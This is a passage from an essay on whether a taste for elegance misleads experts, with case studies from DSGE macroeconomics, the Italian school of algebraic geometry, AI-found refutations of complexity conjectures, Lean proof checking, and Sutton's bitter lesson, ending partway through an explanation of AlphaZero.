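Particle physics beyond the Standard Model cannot supply even 10 successes, let alone 100. A field that tests its predictions within months, such as the search for new materials, might supply that many. But experts in such a field have had their taste corrected many times, so a good result there would be weak evidence that taste is reliable in quantum gravity.

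## Macroeconomic models before and after the 2008 crisis

Macroeconomists receive new figures for output and inflation every quarter, so they can check a forecast much sooner than a physicist can check a theory of heavy particles. Yet after the 2008 financial crisis, critics accused them of the same fault that Hossenfelder finds in physicists. The critics were objecting to dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which many central banks use. In these models, people plan ahead ("dynamic"), random shocks hit the economy ("stochastic"), and supply equals demand in every market at once ("general equilibrium").

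### An economy with one household

The simplest of these models has a single household that stands for everybody. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, sets out its problem. In each period $t$ the household earns wages and interest, and decides how much to consume and how much to save. It wants the largest possible total of present and future utility, the economist's measure of how well off it is, but it gives each later period slightly less weight. Its best plan satisfies

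$$U'(c_t) = \beta\, E_t\big[(1+r_{t+1})\,U'(c_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is consumption, $U'$ is the extra utility from consuming one more unit, $r_{t+1}$ is the interest rate, and $\beta$, a number just below 1, is the lower weight on the future. $E_t$ means the average the household expects, given what it knows at time $t$.

The left side is what the household loses by giving up one unit of consumption today. The right side is the expected gain from saving that unit and spending it next period with interest. The household should save more if the gain is larger than the loss, and spend more if it is smaller. For example, suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, $\beta$ is 0.98 and there is no uncertainty. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, consumption grows by $0.98 \times 1.04 - 1$, or about 1.9 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, it shrinks by about 1 per cent a year, because the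 household prefers to spend more now.

Firms use the household's labour and capital to produce goods, and wages and interest rates adjust until the markets balance. In the first DSGE models, from the early 1980s, random changes in technology caused all booms and recessions. Recessions in these models were an efficient response to unfavourable changes, and governments could only make things worse by fighting them. Later versions, called New Keynesian, added prices and wages that change only occasionally, which lets a central bank affect output. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018), in *On DSGE Models*, estimate that firms in one such model change their prices every 2.3 quarters on average.

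The household also has to forecast future wages and interest rates. Under rational expectations, its forecasts are the ones the model itself implies. John Muth introduced the idea in 1961 with a single market in which producers must decide how much to supply before they know the price. Measured from its normal level, the price is

$$p = -\frac{g}{b}\,p^e - \frac{u}{b},$$

where $p^e$ is the price producers expect, $u$ is a random supply shock that averages zero, and $g$ and $b$ measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. Suppose that $g/b$ is 0.5 and that producers always expect last year's price. If that was 10 above normal, they produce too much and the price falls to 5 below normal, apart from the shock. The year after, it rises to 2.5 above. Their errors follow a pattern that they could easily notice. The only forecast that is right on average is the one that satisfies $p^e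 = -0.5\,p^e$, which is zero.

Economists found rational expectations elegant because the rest of the model determined how people form expectations, so economists no longer had to guess. The economist Thomas Sargent, quoted by Moll, says the idea won because of "its beauty and its utility". His reason is that it eliminates free variables without adding any free parameters. The physicists Hossenfelder describes praised the rigidity of their theories for a similar reason.

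### Lucas's critique

Economists also had a serious practical reason to assume rational expectations. In the 1960s, they used large models with equations estimated from past data to advise governments. In 1976, Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that those equations describe how people behaved under past policies, and that people will behave differently when policy changes.

His first example was consumption. Suppose households base their spending on permanent income, the steady income they expect over the long run, and that half of the past variation in income was permanent and half temporary. An economist who compares spending with income will find that households spend about 50 cents of each extra dollar. If the government then pays everyone a one-off rebate, the estimated equation predicts that they will spend 50 cents of each dollar. But households that know the payment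 is temporary, and can earn 4 per cent on their savings, might spend only about 4 cents per dollar each year. In a DSGE model, economists instead specify what the household wants and work out its new spending plan under each policy.

The critique is hard to dismiss, but it does not show that people have rational expectations. Muth's assumption makes the forecasts of the people in a model agree with the model's own. Consistency does not require this agreement, although it may seem to. Real people may forecast badly, and a model in which they do contradicts neither itself nor any established result.

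Lucas also argued that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model correctly predicts the effects of a new policy. If he was right, economists lose much of the evidence that could correct their models. They can score short-term forecasts every quarter, but governments rarely try the same policy twice under similar conditions.

### What the models left out

The leading macroeconomic models before 2008 mostly had a single household and no banks. A model with one household cannot include mortgage defaults, because a household cannot lend to itself. It also cannot show what happens when some people lose their jobs and others do not. Economists usually solved their equations with linear approximations, which are accurate for small shocks but not for a collapse. Christiano and his colleagues say economists had no choice at the time, because computers could not handle large models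 without the approximation.

In his presidential address to the American Economic Association in 2003, Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, said that the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes". He meant that governments now had more to gain from better taxes than from further smoothing of the economy. To show this, he asked how much consumption a single consumer would give up to be rid of all fluctuations. The answer is approximately

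$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2,$$

where $\gamma$ measures the consumer's dislike of risk and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the fluctuations. US consumption from 1947 to 2001 typically deviated from its trend by 3.2 per cent. With $\gamma = 1$, the answer is 0.05 per cent of consumption, and with $\gamma = 4$, the highest value in common use, it is 0.2 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on treating everyone as one consumer. In an invented example, a recession cuts total consumption by 3 per cent. If $\gamma$ is 4, the loss of utility is more than four times as large when 6 per cent of people lose half their consumption as when everyone loses 3 per cent. Lucas discussed models with unequal risks, but still concluded that better stabilisation could not be worth more than about 0.1 per cent. His data also came from a period without a depression, so he could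 not use them to estimate what preventing one was worth, or how likely another was.

When Time asked Lucas whether he had changed his mind, he suggested waiting until the recession or depression arrived. The recession was the worst in the United States since the 1930s, but output fell by only about 4 per cent, compared with more than 25 per cent after 1929, so his earlier statement was less wrong than it sounded in 2009. However, the financial system had come much closer to collapse than most macroeconomists had thought possible.

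### Krugman's charge and the replies

Krugman (2009), in *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?*, gave the best-known explanation, that economists as a group "mistook beauty, clad in impressive-looking mathematics, for truth". According to the extract in OPE's *Mistaking Mathematical Beauty for Economic Truth*, he accepted that politics and money had played a part but thought the main cause was the desire for an elegant approach that covered everything. It troubled him more that economists had not believed such a crisis could happen than that few had predicted it.

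John Cochrane, then at the University of Chicago, replied within two weeks in *How did Paul Krugman get it so Wrong?* (2009). He complained that Krugman was dismissing everything macroeconomists had done since the mid-1960s. He also argued, in a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Cochrane's Political Economy*, that hardly anyone in Washington paid attention to modern macroeconomic research, so its beauty could not have caused bad policy. This is a partial answer at best, because economists could have believed a wrong model even if no official used it, and central banks were using DSGE models by then. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, call them "quite prominent tools" at many policy institutions.

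Christiano and his colleagues defend economists more convincingly, arguing that they left finance out because of the data. Before 2008, postwar recessions in the United States and western Europe did not seem closely tied to financial trouble. The stock market crash of 1987 and the end of the technology boom in 2001 did little damage to the wider economy. Some economists had built models with imperfect credit markets, but including these imperfections hardly improved the models' fit to the data. Almost everyone, including regulators and bankers, had also missed how large and fragile shadow banks had become. These firms borrow short-term to buy long-term assets, as banks do, but without deposit insurance.

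This weakens Krugman's explanation, because an economist with no taste for elegance could have made the same mistake. But the defence relies on a narrow set of data. By the defenders' own estimate, a full-blown financial crisis happens two or three times a century in a developed country, so sixty quiet years in a few countries were weak evidence that finance could be ignored.

Elegance did have some influence. Most New Keynesian models use a rule under which each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any quarter, regardless of how long ago it last did so. Christiano and colleagues admit that this conflicts with some data on individual prices. They say economists keep the rule partly because it captures sticky prices "in an elegant and tractable manner" and partly because it approximates more realistic models well when inflation is moderate. Elegance is hard to separate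 from convenience in this case, since a simple rule is both prettier and easier to compute with.

After the crisis, economists added the missing banks to their models. In an example based on a model by Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki, shadow banks have assets worth 120 and debts of 100. Even if lenders panicked and forced the banks to sell everything cheaply, the banks could still repay them, so no lender has a reason to panic. Then house prices fall and the assets are worth 110. The banks are still solvent, but a forced sale would now raise only 95. Each lender who expects the others to withdraw should withdraw too, so a small loss can turn into a collapse. The model assumes that people know the chances of such a crisis in advance, which Christiano and his colleagues find implausible. They also doubt that future models will predict the next crisis.

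An earlier draft of their defence, as quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion (2017), was less modest. It called people who dislike DSGE models "dilettantes" and argued that economists can do experiments only in their models. An experiment inside a model shows what follows from the model's assumptions, so it cannot show that they are wrong about the world.

### The forecasting record

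Several central banks had found that DSGE models forecast at least as well as their own staff, and economists took this as evidence for the models. Edge and Gürkaynak checked how good the forecasts were in absolute terms. They re-estimated a leading model for each forecast date from 1992 to 2004, using only the data available at the time, and compared its forecasts with what happened. The table gives the share of the variation in the outcome that each set of forecasts captured.

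| Forecast | DSGE model | Statistical model | Federal Reserve staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 13% | 17% | 48% |
| Inflation, next quarter | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| Inflation, three quarters ahead | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Growth, current quarter | 8% | 0% | 13% |
| Growth, next quarter | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| Growth, three quarters ahead | 8% | 1% | 0% |

All three methods forecast very poorly beyond the current quarter. Predicting the period's average every time would have worked about as well, although nobody could have known that average beforehand. For inflation five quarters ahead, the DSGE model's errors imply a 95 per cent range 3.6 percentage points wide, which is little use to a central bank trying to keep inflation near 2 per cent.

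Edge and Gürkaynak argue that poor forecasts do not count against the model and might even count in its favour. If a central bank can see that inflation will rise, it raises interest rates until the forecast is back on target. When it does this well, inflation misses the target only because of surprises, which nobody can forecast. But they add that a wrong model, in which inflation is just a constant plus random noise, also implies that nobody can forecast it. The poor forecasts therefore hardly help to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

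The crisis was a harder test because there was a large economic change to forecast. Edge and Gürkaynak examined forecasts for the last quarter of 2007, the third quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009. A year ahead, the model and a panel of about 50 private forecasters made similar predictions, and both missed first the recession and then its severity. The private forecasters improved as each quarter approached because they could read the news and the monthly figures. The model's forecasts did not improve in this way, and at one stage it predicted deeply negative interest rates because its equations set no lower limit on them.

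A later model, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's DSGE model, did better on the recovery. It includes imperfect credit markets. Christiano and his colleagues cite a 2018 study which found that the model forecast growth and inflation about as well as private forecasters did, and forecast the slow recovery better than the Federal Reserve's policymakers did. This is evidence for including finance in the models, but it comes from a single recovery. Edge and Gürkaynak had warned that because economists design each new model to explain the last business cycle, its proper test is the first cycle after they build it.

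### Romer's comparison with string theory

Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on economic growth, thought the problem went deeper than a missing financial sector. In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), whose title echoes Lee Smolin's book on physics, he argues that much of the field is no longer science and that it has developed as string theory did. Noahpinion's *The new heavyweight macro critics* (2016) summarises what Romer thinks the two fields share as a community of believers who follow revered elders and ignore the data. In macroeconomics, the elders Romer has in mind are Lucas, Sargent and Edward Prescott, who helped build the first DSGE models.

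His main example of ignored data is the recession of the early 1980s, which followed a sharp rise in interest rates under Paul Volcker, then head of the Federal Reserve. In the first DSGE models, money had no effect on output. His complaint about those models is fair, but most economists had moved on from them by 2016, and Christiano and his colleagues list the same recession among the reasons. They also report that in data from 1951 to 2008, an unexpected cut in interest rates was followed by a gradual rise in output, which the early models cannot explain. In this case economists did use data to choose between models, although they needed assumptions to identify the unexpected cuts.

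Romer's technical argument is stronger. It concerns identification, which is whether data can determine a model's parameters even in principle. If the data show only that two parameters multiply to 6, the parameters could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. Both pairs fit the data equally well, but they imply different effects for a policy that works through only one of the parameters. To choose between them, the economist has to add an assumption that doesn't come from the data. In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, a short summary of the essay, Niepelt reports Romer's view that the assumptions in current models are no more credible than those of the 1970s and much harder to see.

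Many economists now supply these assumptions as prior probabilities. If the prior for the first parameter is centred on 2, the estimate will be near 2, even though the data contributed nothing to that choice. Romer jokes that the software never fails with this method. Christiano and colleagues reply that priors are a good way to bring in other evidence, such as how often shops change their prices, and that careful economists print the prior next to the estimate so readers can see whether the data moved it. This is sound when the outside evidence exists. But Christiano and colleagues concede Romer's basic point that data on the whole economy cannot distinguish between many models that "offer different answers to policy questions".

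The check that failed in macroeconomics was therefore different from the one that failed in string theory. Information Transfer Economics' *Macro is not like string theory* (2016) largely agrees with Romer about macroeconomics but argues that economists should drop the analogy with string theory. String theorists have hardly any relevant measurements, while macroeconomists have plenty that rarely decide between models. The period from 1951 to 2008 contains 232 quarters but only about ten recessions, each with several possible causes, and a model with dozens of adjustable parameters can fit most of them. As a result, economists can keep an elegant model for a long time without ignoring any data.

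### Models with unequal households

Data on individual households have been more decisive. In a model with one household, a cut in interest rates works mainly by leading that household to spend now instead of later. Surveys of household finances showed that this effect is weak for many people, because they have little savings and cannot borrow more. Since about 2015, many macroeconomists have therefore built models in which households differ in income and wealth. In a 2018 model by Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante, a rate cut at first changes the spending of only a few households. Most of the effect comes later, as other people's incomes rise and they spend more.

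The assumption of rational expectations is harder to defend in these models. In a model with one household, interest rates depend on two numbers, the economy's capital and its level of technology. When there are many households, interest rates depend on how wealth is distributed among them, because rich and poor households save differently. A household with rational expectations must therefore forecast the entire distribution of wealth to forecast its mortgage rate. If each number can take ten values, the one-household model has 100 possible states. A crude wealth distribution with ten groups, each of which can have ten sizes, has up to ten billion, and Moll mentions versions with 100,000 groups. Mathematicians call the resulting problem the Master equation.

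Moll argues that if this equation is hard to solve even on the best computers, economists should not assume that ordinary families solve it. Rational expectations spread in the 1970s partly because they made models easy to compute, but they make these models hard to compute. Linear approximations avoid the difficulty but are unsuitable for studying financial crises, which many economists most want to understand.

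Economists sometimes answer such objections with Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic and that economists should judge it by its predictions. That standard is reasonable when economists can use predictions to distinguish good theories from bad ones, but Edge and Gürkaynak found that forecasts often did not allow this.

Choosing a replacement for rational expectations is harder. Sargent has remarked that there are infinitely many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right, so economists who give up the assumption could choose almost any other. Moll admits that he does not have the solution. He proposes that any replacement should make the models easier to solve, let people's beliefs change when policy does, as Lucas demanded, and agree with evidence on how people form expectations. Economists have collected a great deal of that evidence over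 the past twenty years by asking households and firms what they expect, so they can now directly test an assumption they had long judged mainly by its elegance and usefulness.

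## Pure mathematics, where proof checks taste

Pure mathematicians rely on beauty at least as openly as theoretical physicists do, and it has seldom led them to accept something false. They have hardly any data, because nobody can measure most of the objects they study, but a proof can settle one of their questions for good. Macroeconomists, by contrast, have plenty of data that rarely settle which model is right.

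### How taste and proof divide the work

The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that beauty is "the first test" of mathematics and that ugly mathematics does not last. He also judged a theorem by whether it was serious, meaning that it connects many mathematical ideas, as Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers does. A chess problem is genuine mathematics and can be beautiful, but Hardy considered it trivial because it has no bearing on anything outside chess.

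A statement can look beautiful and serious and still be false. The formula $n^2+n+41$ gives 41, 43 and 47 when $n$ is 0, 1 and 2, and it goes on giving primes for the first 40 values. Someone who noticed this might reasonably conjecture that it always does. But at $n = 40$,

$$40^2 + 40 + 41 = 40 \times 41 + 41 = 41^2,$$

which is not prime, so the conjecture is false. Mathematicians use taste to decide which conjectures to pursue, and proofs and counterexamples to decide which to accept.

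Taste also guides the choice of definitions, which a proof cannot show to be wrong. Mathematicians could count 1 as a prime number, but they leave it out because the theory is better without it. If 1 were prime, 6 would be 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and it would no longer be true that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

John von Neumann, who worked in both mathematics and physics, compared the two in *The Mathematician* (1947). Physicists' problems mostly come from outside, for example from an experiment that contradicts a theory, and somebody has to resolve them, whereas a mathematician who gets stuck is free to work on something else. Von Neumann concluded that mathematicians choose their problems and judge their successes mainly on aesthetic grounds. They like problems that are easy to state but very hard to approach until a surprising twist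 makes them easy.

He saw a danger in this for any subject that has moved far from the practical or scientific problems it began with. Its researchers may follow the line of least resistance until it splits into "a multitude of insignificant branches". He thought a subject could avoid this if its neighbours were closer to experience, or if the people leading it had exceptionally good taste. Otherwise the only remedy was to bring in new ideas from experience. He was worried about true theorems that nobody has a reason to care about, which proof cannot rule out. He gave no examples of such a decline, saying they would be too technical, but he did mention two subjects that mathematicians had developed for their own sake, differential geometry and group theory, and both later became very useful in physics.

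Von Neumann also warned against taking mathematical rigour for granted. In the 1920s, L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl argued that many standard methods of proof were unsound, which threatened about half of modern mathematics. Most mathematicians kept using those methods, and von Neumann admitted that he had changed his mind three times. Mathematicians themselves decide what counts as a proof, and a group of them can let the standard slip.

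### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

The best-known example comes from algebraic geometry, the study of shapes that polynomial equations describe, such as the circle $x^2+y^2=1$. From the 1880s, Italian mathematicians including Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and later Francesco Severi made it one of the most admired subjects in mathematics. Their greatest achievement was a classification of algebraic surfaces. They relied heavily on geometric intuition, and often reasoned about a typical surface while assuming that special ones would behave the same way. This worked well for the founders, who knew many examples. But by the 1930s, outsiders had trouble telling which results the school had really proved.

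One of Severi's errors is fairly easy to describe. A node is a point where a surface looks like two cones touching at their tips. In 1946 Severi claimed to prove that a surface with an equation of degree six has at most 52 nodes. Fifty years later, Wolf Barth constructed one with 65:

$$4(\tau^2x^2-y^2)(\tau^2y^2-z^2)(\tau^2z^2-x^2) = (1+2\tau)(x^2+y^2+z^2-1)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The left side is zero on six planes through the origin, and the right side is zero on a sphere. Each pair of planes meets in a line, which makes 15 lines, and each line passes through the sphere at two points. Near any of these 30 points the equation looks like $uv = w^2$, which describes a double cone, so all 30 are nodes. The other 35 take more work to find, and 15 of them are at infinity. Barth's surface has all the symmetries of an icosahedron, so it is just the kind of special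 case that reasoning about typical surfaces can miss.

Severi never accepted that his methods were inadequate. In the 1930s Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, wrote a book about the Italians' results and became convinced while writing it that the subject needed new foundations. He, Bartel van der Waerden and André Weil rebuilt it on abstract algebra, and Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt it again around 1960.

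Many of the Italian theorems survived. In the 1960s Kunihiko Kodaira reproved Enriques's classification by modern methods and extended it. The school's intuition had therefore been a good guide to what was worth proving, but its members went wrong when they relied on it to decide whether a theorem had been proved. A proof provides an outside check on its author's intuition only if someone who doesn't share that intuition can verify it.

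### Speculation and proof

Mathematicians argued about these standards again in the 1990s, when string theorists were giving them results without proofs. In 1991 physicists used string theory to predict that a certain six-dimensional space contains 317,206,375 curves of a particular kind. Two mathematicians had calculated 2,682,549,425 by computer. Their program turned out to contain an error, and others later proved that the physicists' method was right.

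Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn welcomed such work in *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993) but wanted mathematicians to keep it separate from proof. They compared speculation in mathematics to theoretical physics, and proof to experiment. If someone claims a theorem without a full proof, they argued, others have little reason to supply one, because the person who claimed it already has most of the credit. Newcomers can't tell which results they can safely build on. Jaffe and Quinn cited the Italian school as a warning. They proposed that authors label speculative work clearly, call its results conjectures, and leave a large share of the credit for whoever proves them.

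Another of their cautionary examples was William Thurston, who had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof. Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand it, and that proving theorems is only part of this. As a young man he had quickly proved many results in a subject called foliations. Within a few years most other people had left the subject, partly because his papers gave them theorems but not his way of thinking. He put more effort into explaining his ideas about three-dimensional spaces, and many people joined in. He also thought mathematics is reliable mainly because people think carefully about each other's ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments.

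Thurston's judgement about three-dimensional spaces was excellent, and in 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted a proof of Thurston's more general conjecture about them. But Severi and his colleagues also felt they understood their subject, and they still claimed false theorems. Using Jaffe and Quinn's labels would have taken the Italians little effort and saved their successors a good deal of work.

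### Conjectures that experts had wrong

Theoretical computer scientists label their speculation much as Jaffe and Quinn wanted. They can rarely prove that a problem is hard, so they openly assume it is and work out what would follow. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. A simple method checks, for each pair, whether the list contains the number that would bring the sum to zero. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, or half a trillion for a list of a million numbers. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method can lower the exponent 2 by any fixed amount. A similar hypothesis set the exponent at 3 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of a network.

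In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it. The saving has no practical use. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent reduces the work by a factor of $n^{0.0008}$, or about 1.01, and a list would need about $10^{376}$ numbers before the work was halved. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponent, however small, so they are false.

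The reasons for believing them are unusually well documented. About two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written a note on why he believed four hardness assumptions, which he later published on the blog Computational Complexity in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For 3SUM and APSP, he could say only that many people had looked for faster methods without success, and that it was his opinion. The note also covered the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. OpenAI refuted that one in the same month, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes on the same blog. So three of the four beliefs in the note were wrong, and the fourth, P ≠ NP, is the most famous open conjecture in the field. Gasarch also believed the unique games conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved. Five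 conjectures are too few to show how good experts' judgement is in general, but physicists have no comparable record for their sense of elegance.

Gasarch's main reason resembles Dawid's argument for string theory, which relies on physicists having looked for alternatives and found none. The 3SUM case shows how such a search can miss something. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities. The identity that worked dates from 1981, and another researcher used it in 1982 to multiply matrices. Many researchers regarded the problem at the centre of the proof as reliably hard, and matrix multiplication seemed useful only for a different kind of input. People who believe no faster method exists have less reason to look for one, so their failure to find one is weaker evidence than it seems.

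Taste helped somewhat here too. Vassilevska Williams had been convinced for years that some related conjectures were false, and by 2023 one of her students had written up a way to attack them. She later gave two publicly available Claude models the student's notes and the 1982 paper, and each refuted the related conjectures within half an hour. Without the notes, neither succeeded in three attempts.

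None of the field's theorems had to be withdrawn. Many of them are reductions, which prove that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. Researchers had used reductions to argue that dozens of problems must be hard if 3SUM or APSP is. The same proofs now give faster methods for many of those problems, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the outcome "a great success" for the field. The damage would have been much worse if researchers had treated the hypotheses as facts.

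The polynomial Hirsch conjecture comes from linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under limits. Suppose a factory makes $d$ products and has limited labour, steel and other resources. Each limit is a flat wall in a $d$-dimensional space, and the possible plans form a solid shape with a best plan at one of its corners. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. Warren Hirsch asked in 1957 whether $n-d$ edges are always enough to connect any two corners of a shape with $n$ walls. They are enough for a cube, which has six walls and three dimensions, because its opposite corners are three edges apart.

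*Who Solved the Hirsch Conjecture?* (2012) credits Victor Klee and David Walkup with the first counterexample, a shape that extends to infinity, in 1967. Francisco Santos found a finite counterexample in 2010. That left the weaker conjecture that the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in $n$ and $d$. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof on 24 November 2026 that no polynomial is large enough. In 2010 Kalai had led an online collaboration that tried to settle the polynomial conjecture.

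Experts were divided, so this is not a clear case of bad taste. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some expected the conjecture to be true and others false, but most would not have bet either way. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, the subject of another of Kalai's collaborations.

### Proofs that computers check

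AI models can now produce proofs much faster than mathematicians can read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that the model solved under 10 per cent of the problems it attempted.

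About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this eases a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can check every result they use. Lean would also have helped with Severi, because it doesn't accept a step just because it seems obvious.

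OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, expects people to find more errors. The way Lean works is a much better reason to trust it than the fact that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. That fact is weak evidence, because the three papers shared a single error and more than half of all the papers had no code.

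Even so, someone has to check what the code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, includes two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement in the code is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, although it would reject any proof of it.

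The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a programmer means to prove something difficult about all primes above 10, but accidentally states it for even primes above 10. There are none, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a short proof.

Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Definitions can also be a problem. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

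### What a proof leaves open

Even a correct proof cannot show that its definitions describe anything real. This matters when people use a theorem outside mathematics, as alignment researchers do with theorems about idealised agents.

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture passed Lean's check, but Huiberts thinks its practical relevance is limited. The smallest shape it constructs has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. More importantly, real software does not move exactly from corner to corner, a picture she calls a "gross oversimplification". Software commonly changes the limits slightly before starting, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that a simplex method that does this needs only polynomial time. Mathematicians had studied the conjecture for decades partly to learn how fast the simplex method can be, but the disproof applies to a version that programmers don't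 use.

Computer scientists had also proved, long before 2026, that 3SUM requires about $n^2$ steps if each step may only compare a weighted sum of three of the numbers with zero. That theorem is still true, but it does not apply to the new algorithm, which turns the numbers into a network and counts triangles with matrix multiplication. Anyone who took the theorem as evidence about computers in general was relying on a definition of an algorithm that excluded this method.

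## The bitter lesson in artificial intelligence research

Artificial intelligence researchers can often find out within days whether an idea works by running it on a computer. Yet for decades they built systems around their own understanding of a problem. The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that this habit had repeatedly failed.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton claims that in the long run, general methods that can use more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject, because computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halved every two years, the same budget would buy nearly three times as much at the end of a three-year project, but about 1,000 times as much after twenty years. Researchers who plan one project at a time therefore underestimate how much computation will matter.

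Sutton thinks two kinds of method can use almost unlimited computation. Search tries out many possibilities, such as sequences of moves in a game, and learning adjusts a system to fit data or experience. He accepts that building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher. But progress then levels off, and the added knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

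Sutton's first case is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. Many computer-chess researchers were dismayed and objected that people don't play that way. Deep Blue is a weaker example than Sutton suggests, because it contained a great deal of chess knowledge as well. Its designers spent most of the time between the two Kasparov matches improving the part that scored positions.

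Go is a better example. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the game is so subtle that no scientist found hand-made rules that could judge its positions successfully. AlphaGo learned to judge positions from records of games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself.

In speech recognition, some entrants in a US government competition in the 1970s built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract into their systems. Others used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that treat speech as a series of unseen states and estimate how likely each state is to produce a given sound. Sutton says the statistical methods won, although they took decades to dominate natural language processing.

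Computer vision researchers used to hand-design the features a program should look for, such as edges. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features from labelled photographs, entered the annual ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the photographs. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) reports that this error rate was more than 10 percentage points lower than those of earlier systems.

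### Two chess programs

Chess shows the technical difference most clearly, because strong programs of both kinds have played each other. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, judged a position $s$. People had designed a long list of features $\phi_i(s)$, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. Stockfish multiplied each by a weight $w_i$ and added them up:

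$$v(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s).$$

In a simplified example, an extra knight might count +3 and an exposed king −0.5, for a total of 2.5. Stockfish then looked ahead with alpha-beta search, which assumes that both players choose their best moves and skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose one move guarantees at least +1. If the opponent has a reply to a second move that leads to −2, the program can reject the second move without examining other replies. Many more rules, which programmers had refined over decades, determined which lines it examined most deeply.

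AlphaZero, from the company DeepMind, replaced nearly all of this with a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers $\theta$. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The numbers were random at first. AlphaZero then played 44 million games against itself. Before each move it explored 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rated highly, that had led to good positions, or that it had rarely tried. The share of attention each move received gave a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which was usually better than $\mathbf{p}$ because it came from looking ahead. Once a game had ended with result $z$, training adjusted the network to reduce

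$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises bad forecasts as the Brier score does. The second term trains the network to predict the move probabilities produced by its own search. If the search gave two moves probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent and the network gave them 50 per cent each, this term would be 0.69. It would fall to 0.50 if the network matched the search. The last term keeps the network's weights small.

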